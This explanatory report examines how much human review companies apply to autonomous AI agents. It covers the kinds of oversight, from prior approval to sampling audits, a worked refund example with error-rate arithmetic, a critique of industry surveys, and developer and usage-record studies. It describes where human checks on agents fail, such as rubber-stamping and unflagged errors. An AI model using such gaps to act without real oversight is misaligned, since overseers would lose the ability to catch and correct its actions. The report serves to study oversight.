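# How much human review companies apply to the work of autonomous AI agents

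## What counts as human review of an agent's work

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions, often many in a row, toward a goal. Companies now use agents to answer customers, write and run code, and process claims, invoices and loans. Human review of an agent means that a person looks at some part of this work and can still change something in response. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. Both parts matter, because an employee can correct a mistaken payment only if they see it and have the authority to act on it.

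A person can review an agent's work at different times, from the day someone sets up the agent to an audit weeks after the work is finished. The timing greatly affects what they can notice and undo.

### One refund

The following example, including its figures, is invented. An online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. A customer who bought two lamps for $80 in total asks for a refund because one arrived broken. The shop's policy is to refund only the broken item, so the right amount is $40.

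OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, written for product and engineering teams, divides an agent into a model, tools and instructions. In the shop, the model is a large language model that reads the customer's message and picks the next step. The instructions contain the refund policy, and the tools connect the model to the order database, the payment processor and the email system. An action is a step the agent takes through a tool. This request might need five actions: opening the order, reading the delivery record, issuing the refund, updating the customer's file and sending a reply. The first two only read data, while the other three change something outside the agent. The output is what the agent has produced when it stops, which here is a settled request and a reply to the customer. A coding agent's output would be a finished change to a program.

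The percentage of an agent's work that humans review depends on the unit counted, such as single actions or whole tasks. If an agent takes five actions to process each refund and an employee approves only the payment, she reviews 20% of the actions but 100% of the refunds. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts single tool calls for most of the agents it covers, because Anthropic, which sells the underlying model, could not see how its customers' systems combined those calls. The company acknowledges that it therefore could not reconstruct longer sequences of actions.

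Now suppose the agent issues the refund through the payment processor Stripe but leaves out the amount. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* explains that a partial refund needs an explicit amount in cents. Without one, Stripe returns the whole payment, so the customer gets $80. The agent's plan ("refund the broken lamp") was correct and its reply will read well, which makes this error useful for examining which reviewers might have caught it.

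### Where a person could check it

The first opportunity for review comes before any customer writes, when someone decides which tools the agent gets and within what limits. OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it only reads data, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The payment processor sets some limits too. Stripe sends refunds only to the payment method the customer used, and never lets them total more than the original charge, so the agent cannot pay out $8,000 or pay a stranger. These limits apply to every refund without anyone having to check. They do not stop the mistaken $80 refund, because $80 was the original charge. The person who sets permissions reviews types of action before there are any actual customers to consider, so she could have prevented this error only by foreseeing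 it, for instance by making the refund tool reject any call without an amount.

Permissions can also widen later. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes standing grants, in which a reviewer approves a pattern of operation once and later operations that fit it run without a new request. AWS considers these grants useful for truly routine operations, but points out that they change the point at which a person exercises judgment.

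Under prior approval, a person must agree before the refund takes effect. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a developer documentation page, describes how this works for an agent that cancels orders. The model picks the action, but the software saves the state of the run and records a request for approval instead of running the tool. The company's program then approves or rejects the request and resumes the run from the saved state, either immediately or much later. No money moves while the request is pending, so a rejection loses only time.

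What an approver can notice depends on what her screen shows. The sample code on that page prints the tool's name and then approves the request automatically. That is fine as a placeholder for a real decision, but a shop that showed its staff only the tool's name would be asking them to approve "refund" without seeing the order or the amount. An approver who sees "$80" beside the order and the customer's message has a fair chance of noticing a wrong amount. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) observes that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a single tool call.

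An approval step doesn't have to involve an employee. OpenAI lets "a person or policy" decide, and approval by a program may be a good check, but it isn't human review. In the shop, a customer's approval of their own refund doesn't count either, because the customer gains if the refund is a mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that agents that ask their users for approval blur the line between user and overseer.

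The shop could instead let the agent finish its work and have an employee approve the output. If the message about the refund for the broken lamp doesn't state the amount, she can't tell from it whether the refund is correct. If the agent has already issued the refund, she is approving only the email. Zhu and Cai describe a request for approval that follows an irreversible action as "notification rather than control". Her approval is a check on the payment only if the agent drafts both the refund and the reply, and neither is sent until she approves it.

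A supervisor who watches the agent live sees its actions as they run and can interrupt. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on robot control, distinguishes pausing or stopping a system from taking it over. In the shop, taking over means that the supervisor answers the customer herself. Zhu and Cai warn that an operator who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. A refund call with a missing amount, for example, looks much like a correct full refund. If she notices the mistake a moment too late, she has what Stripe's *Canceling a refund* describes as a "very short window" to cancel a card refund by hand in Stripe's web dashboard, and she cannot recall the email. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes an observer with even less control, who has activity logs and an emergency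 off-switch. Such an observer could shut the agent down but could not correct an individual refund.

In exception-only review, people see only the cases that a rule or model has flagged. OpenAI names two triggers for bringing in a person: the agent has failed repeatedly, for example to understand what the customer wants, or the action is high-risk, such as a large refund (the approval threshold sets how large). The reviewer can study the whole case and, if the agent paused before acting, can still stop the action. But the lamp refund is small and the agent had no difficulty with it, so the request isn't flagged and is completed without any human involvement. This is known as straight-through processing.

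The last kind of review is the sampling audit, in which an employee checks a random share of closed requests. The auditor has time to compare the order, the message and the payment, and will probably notice the $80 refund if this request is in the sample. But the refund may be hard to undo by then. According to Stripe, the customer sees the credit about 5–10 business days after the refund, and once cancellation is no longer possible, the shop has to charge the customer again. Checkout.com, another payment processor, never allows cancellation. According to its help page *Can a refund be canceled or voided?*, its support staff may be able to reverse a refund after it has cleared, or the shop can make a new charge after notifying the customer. Few shops would do either to recover $40. The audit is worth having because an auditor who finds several such refunds can get the tool fixed.

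### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Companies and researchers often call all of this "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces the phrase to aviation, where the human is a user who must prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorizes consequential actions, and to machine learning, where human feedback is used to train the model further. A person who labels last month's conversations as training data is in the loop in the machine-learning sense but cannot affect any refund already paid.

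Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a sharper test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default but she can prevent, change or override them. The paper compares being in the loop to a gate and being on the loop to a switch. The shop employee is in the loop under prior approval, because the refund waits while she is at lunch, and on the loop under live monitoring, because it goes out without her.

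The test separates arrangements that look alike on a screen. If refunds go out after ten minutes unless somebody objects, staff are on the loop, even though they see the same list of pending refunds as they would under prior approval. Baum and Laux also place on the loop the auditor, who corrects the agent's future behavior, and the person who sets and revises its permissions, who limits it in advance. Neither handles an individual refund while it is in progress. Of the people on the loop, only those who can act before a decision takes effect can change that decision.

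Exception-only review as a whole fits neither label. If the agent waits for the employee's decision, she controls what happens to flagged requests, but she has no part in the rest. Baum and Laux accept that the choice of label depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026), however, uses "human-in-the-loop" for this division of labor, in which agents make most routine decisions and people handle exceptions and high-risk cases. A company can therefore correctly claim, by one published definition, to have a human in the loop even if no person reviews most of its cases.

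Requiring human approval before an agent can act does not guarantee careful review. A mandatory sign-off counts as "in the loop" however routine it is, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* names rubber-stamping, approval by people who have stopped paying attention, as an open problem for agents that ask for approval. How much reviewers actually stop has to be measured, because their place in the process determines only what they could stop.

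### Coverage, catch rate and the errors that get through

Review coverage is the share of an agent's actions or outputs that a person looks at. Catch rate is the share of errors in that reviewed work that the reviewer notices and stops. Coverage is easy to read from a log, but catch rate is harder to measure because a log of 1,000 approvals looks the same whether the agent made no mistakes or the reviewer missed them all.

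Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which a person has to pick out evidence of a problem from everything else in view. They say the evidence must be available, and the reviewer must notice it, interpret it correctly, and have the authority, skill and practical means to intervene (legal tests of human involvement include similar conditions). If any of these conditions isn't met, the error gets through. For example, if the approval screen leaves out the amount, the catch rate for the $80 refund is close to zero, even with a careful reviewer.

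Let N be the number of outputs, e the share of them that are wrong, c the coverage and d the catch rate. The number of errors that get through is then

N × e × (1 − c × d).

N × e is the number of errors the agent makes, and c × d is the fraction of them that review stops. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent settles 10,000 requests (N) and gets 2% of them wrong (e), which makes 200 errors. Staff review 70% of the outputs (c) and catch half of the errors they see (d), so review stops 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of the errors, or 70, and the other 130 reach customers. The company could accurately say that it reviews 70% of the agent's work, even though its review misses 65% of the errors.

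The formula assumes that reviewed outputs are as likely to be wrong as unreviewed ones. Exception-only review deliberately breaks this assumption, because flags are meant to find errors. For this kind of review, c must be the share of errors that are flagged, which may be far higher or lower than the share of all outputs that are flagged. The rows below use the same 10,000 outputs and 200 errors. All values are invented, and the reviewers act before the refund goes out.

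| Arrangement | Outputs reviewed | Errors that reach a reviewer | Catch rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most outputs, chosen at random | 70% | 70% | 50% | 130 |
| Every output, with less time for each | 100% | 100% | 35% | 130 |
| Flagged cases, with flags that find most errors | 10% | 60% | 50% | 140 |
| Flagged cases, with flags that miss most errors | 10% | 5% | 50% | 195 |

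Reviewing every output works no better here than reviewing 70% of them, because the reviewer has less time for each one. Reviewing only a flagged 10% works nearly as well if the flags are good, but may be little better than no review if they are bad, even though coverage is 10% in both cases.

Reviewers also reject correct outputs. In the first row, they look at about 6,860 correct outputs. If they wrongly reject 1% of those, they block about 69 proper refunds to catch 70 improper ones. The formula omits these wrongful rejections, which are one reason a company cannot simply tell its staff to be more suspicious.

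A sampling audit can reduce future errors by lowering e, the error rate before review. It stops none of the current errors, since the refunds have already gone out. But if the auditor's findings lead to a repair that halves e from 2% to 1%, the next 10,000 requests will contain 100 errors before anyone reviews them, fewer than the 130 left by reviewing 70% of outputs with no repair. An audit can also estimate e, but an auditor who misses half of the errors will report a rate of 1% when the true rate is 2%.

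Measuring the catch rate requires knowing where the errors are, and the direct way to know is to plant some. Zhu and Cai want evaluations to test whether a person detects a planted error, and to measure how good the intervention is and how long it takes, because the presence of an approval button does not show any of these things. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) likewise asks organizations to audit their human oversight regularly, in addition to requiring human approval at significant checkpoints such as high-stakes or irreversible actions.

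The lowest product of coverage and catch rate that a company can accept depends on how much harm an error does and whether anyone can reverse it. If each of the 130 errors overpays a customer by $20, the shop loses $2,600, probably less than the reviewers' wages. At $2,000 each, the loss is $260,000. Some errors, such as a wrongly denied insurance claim, also harm people who never chose to use the agent. The important questions are therefore what coverage and catch rate are in practice, and in which kinds of work their product is too low for the stakes.

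## What companies say about how much they review

Surveys give the widest view of review coverage across industries, but they record what managers believe happens, and none of the figures below measures the share of errors that reviewers catch. Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, reports in *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026) that humans verify 69% of agents' decisions. Ten months later, the consultancy Avanade and the research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 managers, and more than half had AI that could act without routine review or without approval, according to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better*. These results can both be accurate, because Dynatrace's figure is a share of decisions and Avanade's is a share of managers.

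### The main surveys

The earliest figures worth comparing date from mid-2025. In July, Harvard Business Review (HBR) Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders in a study sponsored by AWS and the automation company Workato. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents*, reports that 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own. Another 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised or noncore work. These answers show how much leaders trusted agents, not how much their companies reviewed agents' work. Only 9% of the organizations had fully deployed agents, so most respondents were judging something their company was still testing or didn't have. A few weeks before the HBR survey, the research and advisory company Gartner (2025) asked IT application leaders about agents that need no human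 oversight, and 15% were considering, piloting or deploying them.

Later surveys include more questions about what companies actually do. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports the technology news site's own survey. Gravitee, which sells software for governing agents, published *2.4 million AI agents operating at major firms with no human oversight* (2026) as a press release. Gillespie's *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work* (2026) presents a survey for Zapier, which sells workflow automation. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* covers a survey by Illumio, whose security software limits which systems can communicate with each other. The Indian IT services company Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) announced its study in November 2026, and the Russian trade outlet Sostav reported the details.

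| Sponsor | Date | Respondents | Question or answer, as published | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | May–June 2025 | 360 IT application leaders | Considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents | Leaders with plans or projects | 15% |
| Workato and AWS (HBR Analytic Services) | July 2025 | 603 business and technology leaders | Fully trust agents to run core processes autonomously | Leaders' trust | 6% |
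| Dynatrace | Nov.–Dec. 2025 | 919 senior leaders, firms with revenue of $100 million or more | Agent decisions "currently verified by a human" | Decisions, or possibly respondents | 69% |
| VentureBeat | June 2026 | 157 people, firms with 100 or more employees | Would let an agent deploy a code or system change on automated tests alone | Firms' rules for one kind of action | 34% already do for low-risk agents; 33% are building toward it |
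| Gravitee | Published June 2026 | 750 chief technology officers and engineering vice presidents, US and UK | Agents with "no human in the loop" | Agents | One third |
| Zapier | July 2026 | 518 US executives, firms with an AI policy | Which of four levels of human approval applies | Firms | 15% none; 30% high-stakes actions only; 29% most actions; 26% every feasible action |
| Illumio | October 2026 | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Let AI do what "would have required human approval a year ago" | Firms that changed something | 70% |
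| Avanade | November 2026 | 3,600 managers, firms with revenue above $500 million | AI can act "without routine review" or finish processes with "no human approval" | Managers' beliefs about their teams' systems | 54–59%, by type of AI |
| TCS | November 2026 | Over 1,300 leaders in 25 countries | Let agents decide without human sign-off in several functions at once | Firms | 10% |

The wording in the fourth column is not always exact. VentureBeat describes its question closely, and Gillespie lists Zapier's four answers. Dynatrace and Gravitee give their results but not the question. For the HBR, Illumio, Avanade and TCS surveys, the wording comes from news reports, so some of it may be a journalist's paraphrase.

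### How one company can fit most of these results

In this invented example, a company has eight agents in five teams, and the agents make 1,000 decisions a week. In two teams, an employee approves every decision before it takes effect. In the other three, the agents act on their own.

| Team | Agents | Decisions per week | Decisions a person reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 1 | 500 | 500 |
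| Accounts payable | 1 | 190 | 190 |
| Warehouse | 2 | 150 | 0 |
| IT | 3 | 110 | 0 |
| Marketing | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 1,000 | 690 |

Surveys of the same week of work could produce different figures depending on what they counted. A survey that counted decisions would find that humans verify 69% of them. One that counted agents would find that six of the eight (75%) act without review. If a researcher asked the five team managers whether their AI acts without routine review, three (60%) would say yes.

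The company also fits several other rows of the survey table. It belongs to TCS's 10% because agents decide without sign-off in three functions. It has heavy oversight on Zapier's scale because humans approve most of what the AI does. If the IT team stopped approving its agents' changes last spring, the company also belongs to Illumio's 70%.

These percentages don't measure how much the missing review matters. The warehouse agents may only be reordering packing tape, while the IT agents could be changing who has access to the customer database. IT accounts for 11% of the decisions, but its unreviewed errors may well do the most damage.

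The surveys differ in more than their unit of counting. Avanade's five categories include predictive analytics and robotic process automation, which is software that repeats fixed steps such as copying invoice data from one system to another. Companies ran such software unattended long before they had agents. The category closest to agents, conversational AI and virtual agents, has the highest figure, 59%. Help Net Security reports this figure only as the total for two different answers. A system that acts "within defined rules without routine review" may still send unusual cases to a person, which is exception-only review, while one that finishes whole processes with no human approval may not.

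### What the wording leaves out

Dynatrace's 69% figure for human verification could be a share of agent decisions or a share of companies, and verification could mean that someone looks at a dashboard. On one page, Dynatrace labels the figure as the share of agent decisions "currently verified by a human". In the text of the same page, it instead attributes the finding to more than two-thirds of respondents, whose staff validate decisions with data quality checks, logs and reviews of whether the AI's behavior has drifted.

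Another result in the same report casts doubt on the first reading. When Dynatrace asked how companies validate their agents, only 47% named human review of the agents' outputs. If those companies reviewed every output and the others reviewed none, the average company would review 47% of its outputs, well short of 69%. The two figures are still compatible if respondents could pick only a few methods, if the companies that review also run most of the agents, or if "verified" covers more than looking at outputs. Without the question's wording, readers can't tell which explanation is right, so the 69% is weak evidence that people look at most of what agents do.

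Dynatrace also asked companies what kinds of agents they were building, and found that 13% were building only autonomous agents, 23% only human-supervised ones, and 64% both. In its press release, Dynatrace (2026) reports that 87% were building or deploying agents that require human supervision, which combines the 23% and the 64%. Counted the same way, 77% were building autonomous agents (13% plus 64%). The trade site APMdigest published the claim that "Only 13% of organizations use fully autonomous agents", which leaves out the 64% building both kinds.

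The TCS figure also lost a qualifier. The headline of the company's own release reads "just 10% let AI act without human oversight". According to Sostav, the 10% are organizations that let agents decide without human sign-off in several business functions at once. A retailer whose only agent handles customer service and issues every refund unsupervised would not be counted. The share of companies with at least one unsupervised agent must therefore be at least 10%, and could be much higher.

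VentureBeat's 66% figure combines current practice with plans. Only 34% of companies already let an agent "deploy a code or system change to production" after automated tests without a human check, and only for low-risk agents. Another 33% were engineering their systems to allow it within a year (the two shares add up to 67% because of rounding), and some of those projects will probably take longer. A further 22% ruled it out for the foreseeable future. The question covers only one kind of action, so a company could answer yes and still have an employee approve every payment.

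In Zapier's survey, 26% of executives said humans approve every AI-powered action that is feasible to review manually. This was the strictest of the four answers, but respondents had to decide what was feasible. A company whose agent takes thousands of actions a day could choose it while reviewing only 50, if that is all its staff can manage. The headline figure of 45% combines the two groups with the least review. At the other 55% of companies, humans approve most actions or every feasible one. Gillespie also reports that 62% of companies vary their approval policy by department or function, so for many of them no single answer was correct.

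A company could truthfully tell Illumio that it lets AI do something that needed approval a year ago whether it had stopped requiring approval for one kind of password reset or for everything. Some of Illumio's other results have also changed in retelling, from what organizations would allow to what they already allow. Help Net Security writes that roughly three in ten organizations "would let" an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment (the live system that customers use) unchecked. In TechRadar's *Report claims AI is recommending risky security moves*, 32% of organizations "let" AI conduct such investigations and 29% permit unsupervised code changes.

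The largest number in this literature, Gravitee's figure for fully autonomous agents, is also the least reliable. Gravitee claims that 2,445,553 were at work "by the latest count", out of 7,239,650 agents in US and UK businesses. The first number is 33.78% of the second, rounded down to a whole agent, so Gravitee most likely multiplied a survey percentage by an estimated total rather than counting agents. Gravitee doesn't explain in its press release how it turned answers from 750 executives into a total for two countries. Even an exact total would not justify seven digits, because a yes-or-no question put to 750 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, or roughly 245,000 agents either way.

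The headline of that release also goes further than the survey result. It describes the agents as having "no human oversight whatsoever", but the text defines them as able to decide and act without approvals. A person may still monitor such agents, which is human-on-the-loop rather than human-in-the-loop oversight.

The surveys conflict much less when their qualifiers are included. The low figures concern critical or broad work: 6% of leaders fully trusted agents with core processes, 10% of companies let them decide in several functions at once, and 15% have no human approval at all. HFS Research (2026), an analyst firm, similarly surveyed 505 executives at very large companies and found that only 7% operated AI with high autonomy in critical workflows. The high figures (54–59% and 70%) concern any work at all, and the 34% in between is for low-risk agents. Most plausibly, few companies let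 agents run their most important work unchecked, but a majority let AI do something unchecked.

HFS Research and the outsourcing company Genpact surveyed 545 executives. Express Computer's *92% of executives say Agentic AI will fundamentally change business operations* reports that nearly 80% of organizations ran agents in supervised modes, with humans keeping final approval over most actions. The closest comparable figure in Zapier's survey is 55%. Zapier's question covers AI-powered work in general rather than agents alone, which may explain part of the gap.

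### Who answers and who pays

Several surveys suggest that many respondents don't know enough to answer even a precise question accurately. Illumio found that 84% of its respondents said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions* (2026) covers a survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which 40% of organizations had at some point been unable to reconstruct what an agent did, and 53% of engineers logged agents' actions under their own names or access tokens. If a log attributes agents' changes to engineers, a company can't use it to work out what share of agents' changes a human reviewed.

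The data security company Rubrik surveyed over 1,600 IT and security leaders, and only 23% said they had full visibility into the agents in their environments. Rubrik's researchers thought even that figure was probably too high, according to IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen*. Executives who don't know which agents their company has can only guess what share of those agents' decisions people verify.

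Many companies also lack a written rule that a respondent could look up. In its *2026 State of AI in the Enterprise* report, Deloitte found that about 80% of the organizations surveyed had no mature governance for agents, such as clear boundaries between decisions an agent can make alone and those that need human approval. Respondents at such companies have to answer from impressions, which vary with seniority. The cybersecurity company Darktrace asked how much autonomy AI has in security operations, the teams that detect and respond to attacks. High autonomy, meaning that AI can take some corrective actions by itself, was chosen by 14% of all respondents and 18% of executives. Overall, 70% said that AI acts with human approval. The difference between executives and respondents overall is small, but most of the surveys in the main table were of executives and other senior staff rather than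 the people who do the reviewing.

Questions about a specific control are easier to answer accurately than questions about whether oversight is "heavy", because a respondent can check whether a rule exists. Palo Alto Networks asked whether organizations enforce manual security reviews, and 37% did, although 99% used agents for autonomous or semiautonomous actions in software development. The other 63% may still do some review, since a programmer can read an agent's code for ordinary mistakes without a formal security review.

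The sponsors have different commercial interests in the results. Gravitee and Illumio sell products that restrict or govern agents, so widespread unsupervised use helps their sales. Gravitee published its figures to promote a documentary that calls on firms to "take back control" of their agents. TCS and Genpact, which sell help with deploying AI, emphasize how few companies have moved beyond supervision. Avanade is an exception because it sells AI consulting but reports widespread autonomy. It also reports that 87% of the managers need a better way to approve, monitor and control AI.

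Zapier sells both automation and a feature that pauses a workflow for human approval, so it has an interest on both sides. Gillespie concludes that companies that approve every feasible action get no better output than companies that check only high-stakes work. The published results don't compare the two groups' output quality, so this is a vendor's advice rather than a survey finding. A sponsor's interest doesn't make the percentages false, but it does affect which ones appear in the headline, as the choice between 45% and 55% shows.

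Sample design limits some of the surveys more than others. Zapier questioned only companies with a formal AI policy, and companies without one may well review less. VentureBeat's 157 respondents chose to take part, and even a random sample of that size would give its 34% figure a margin of error of about 7 points. In the same survey, 70% of the 57 respondents from larger companies said their company already allowed deployment without human review or was building toward it, against 64% of the 100 from smaller ones. VentureBeat concludes that its sample reverses the belief that large, regulated organizations keep a human in the loop longest. It calls the figures directional, but a 6-point difference between groups this small could easily be due to chance. Avanade surveyed far more people, 3,600 managers, but the larger sample doesn't make the merged answer any clearer.

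### Whether companies review less than they did

None of these surveys gives results for the same question about human review at two different dates. The 6% from 2025 and the 15% that Zapier found in 2026 are not comparable, because the first is the share of leaders who fully trusted agents with core processes and the second is the share of companies with no human approval. Trust and practice can differ widely. In Zapier's survey, 49% of executives personally trusted AI to make most decisions without human review, over three times the share whose companies had removed approval altogether. Gartner's 15% includes leaders who were only considering autonomous agents, so its match with Zapier's 15% is not evidence that nothing changed.

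Two sponsors repeat some questions. Sostav reports that the share of leaders in the TCS study who found AI's effect on jobs hard to judge rose from 4% in 2024 to 19% in 2026, but gives no earlier figure for the 10%. VentureBeat surveys technology leaders every month. It rebuilt its questionnaire in June 2026, so it declined to compare the results with those for April and May, but it repeated some of the June questions in July. *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake* (2026), a summary of the July results by the consultancy Renascence, reports that 13% of 108 companies trusted automated tests, up from 5% in June. The rise was from about eight respondents to about 14, in self-selected samples, and it concerns trust in tests rather than how much people review. Dynatrace calls its report "inaugural", so a second edition could provide a real comparison if it keeps the question.

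The remaining evidence of change comes from recollections and plans, and most of it suggests a move toward less prior approval. The 70% in Illumio's survey compared their company with its own past. Their answers are the most direct evidence, but they depend on memory and include trivial changes. A third of VentureBeat's respondents were working to remove the human check from some deployments. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) reports that 61% of leaders expect most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with humans overseeing them. However, 26% of VentureBeat's respondents named human review workflows as the evaluation and reliability investment that would grow most over the next year, while 16% named automated testing. Companies may be dropping approval for some actions while hiring reviewers for others.

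The surveys therefore suggest that many companies have stopped requiring approval for at least some actions, and that more intend to. They do not show how much review coverage has fallen, or whether it has fallen at every company that dropped an approval step. Coverage can also fall at a company that keeps all its approval steps. If the invented company's agents made 2,000 decisions a week instead of 1,000, and its staff still had time to review only 690, coverage would drop from 69% to about 35%, even though a manager could truthfully say that the company had given its agents no new authority.

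## What usage records and interviews with developers show

Developers who build agents know more precisely than the surveyed managers when people get involved in an agent's work, and companies that sell AI models can count what agents do with them. The two main studies of this kind come from a team led by the University of California, Berkeley, which questioned developers, and from Anthropic, which analyzed its own usage records. Both suggest that people remain closely involved in most agents' work, but neither measured the share of agents' mistakes that reviewers catch.

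### How far agents run before they need a person

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, carried out between April and November 2025. Its main results use only the 86 survey replies about deployed systems, meaning those in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so each percentage is based on fewer than 86 answers.

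Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent can take before it needs input from its user, 68% said at most 10 and 47% said at most four. (The paper sometimes gives the first limit as "fewer than 10", but the survey form offered "Ten or fewer".) The limits were looser when Pan and colleagues included prototypes and research systems. The teams they interviewed said they deliberately restrict production agents to keep them reliable. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one AI agent used in insurance always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It completes each task by itself but cannot change the plan.

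An agent that takes few steps can still act without review. The hypothetical refund agent needs only five actions, so a limit of 10 would let it finish the whole request. Even a limit of four would allow the refund, which is its third action. The survey question was "how many steps or cycles can execute autonomously until user input is required", and that input may be a missing detail or a new request rather than a decision about what the agent has done. The user may not be a person, since 7.5% of the deployed systems mainly serve other software.

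Some of the interviewed teams also limit what an agent can do, however many steps it takes. Six teams allow their agents only to read data. One of these agents diagnoses failures in live computer systems and proposes repairs, but an engineer carries them out, which works as prior approval. Three other teams run their agents in isolated copies of their systems. One of those agents rewrites code for a newer software version. It is tightly controlled, but its changes go into the main program once automated checks pass, without requiring a person to read the code.

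### Human checks and the 74% figure

In the same survey, 74% of respondents said they rely on human checks to evaluate their agent. The question asked which methods gave developers confidence that their system consistently produces good outputs, and respondents could select as many as they liked. The manual methods included expert review, ratings from a crowd of reviewers, and red teaming, in which people try to make the agent fail with misleading prompts. A team that regularly red-teams its agent but never reads the replies customers receive could be counted in the 74%, so the figure doesn't measure the same thing as Dynatrace's claim that humans verify 69% of agents' decisions.

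The figure is therefore the share of systems with some manual check, and a person could review anywhere from 1% to 100% of the outputs of any one system. Pan and colleagues write in their abstract that these teams "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents weren't asked which method mattered most, and 52% of them also used an AI model as a judge. Only 31 people answered, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

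In the interviews, every team that used an AI judge combined it with human review. At two of them, one automating insurance work and the other assisting cloud engineers and business staff, the judge scores its confidence in each output. Experts review the outputs with low scores and a random sample of the rest, which combines exception-only review with a sampling audit.

In a hypothetical example, an agent produces 1,000 outputs a week and the judge sends the 100 with the lowest scores to experts. The experts also check a 5% sample of the other 900, or 45 outputs, so review coverage is 14.5%. If 20 outputs are wrong and the judge gives low scores to 12 of them, eight errors remain among the 900. The sample will catch an average of 0.4 of these a week, so it stops almost none of the judge's mistakes. But after 50 weeks, the experts will have checked 2,250 outputs that the judge was confident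 about and found about 20 errors. That is enough to estimate how often the judge is wrong when it is confident, which the team would otherwise have no regular way of finding out.

Such checks matter most where errors aren't immediately obvious. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but the insurance team often learns of a mistake only through a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval. It is harder to say how common these arrangements are, because Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own networks and industry events. They present their results as evidence of how teams work rather than as fixed estimates of how many work that way. Teams willing to describe their agents to researchers may also be more careful than average.

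### A million tool calls, classified by a model

Anthropic studied usage records, which don't depend on what developers choose to report. It took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that agents made through its public API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. It then used its own model, Claude, to estimate from each call and the surrounding instructions and conversation whether a human was involved and how complex the task was. By these estimates, 73% of calls had a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A human was involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of calls for complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

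Privacy constraints kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the data, so they tested Claude's labels on internal data where they could. When Claude found no human involvement, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. A transcript can contain a person's words without that person steering the agent, for example when the agent is moderating a message someone posted. If Claude labels 73 of 100 calls as involving a person and 10 of those labels are wrong, the true number is about 63. It is very unlikely to be above 73, because the other 27 labels are almost all correct. Anthropic therefore calls its involvement figures an upper bound.

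The bound covers only human involvement that appears in the text Claude reads. If an agent drafts a refund and the shop's software holds the draft until an employee approves it, the transcript may not mention the employee, in which case Claude would count the call as having no human involvement. The share of calls that someone eventually reviews could therefore be higher than 73%. It could also be much lower, because a person can steer a conversation without looking at each call the agent makes.

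Anthropic gives two likely reasons why human involvement falls as tasks become more complex. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may bring more of the complex tasks. Both reasons are plausible, but the true gap could be wider or narrower than 20 points, because the 87% and 67% figures are upper bounds and Claude may overestimate involvement more on one kind of task than on the other.

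Counting tool calls also gives the most weight to agents that make many of them. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the sample, partly because a coding agent may edit files repeatedly to finish one task. For example, 10 programming tasks with 100 calls each would total 1,000 calls, as would 200 refund requests with five calls each. If a person were involved in all of the programming and none of the refunds, human involvement would be 50% when measured by calls but less than 5% when measured by tasks.

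The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is a share of calls, so it can understate how many tasks include one. An agent that makes 125 calls per task, and whose only irreversible action is a final email to a customer, takes irreversible actions in 0.8% of its calls but in every task. The 73% average also doesn't show how often a person was involved in the irreversible calls. Anthropic couldn't distinguish actual use from tests, so some calls may have had no real consequences. It couldn't tell, for example, whether the cryptocurrency trades that some agents ordered ever took place.

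### From approving actions to watching them

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could switch to full auto-approve, which let it act without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 used it in over 40%. Each session consists of turns, which start when Claude begins working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

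Anthropic infers that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop as they gain experience. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and it advises policymakers against requiring approval of every action.

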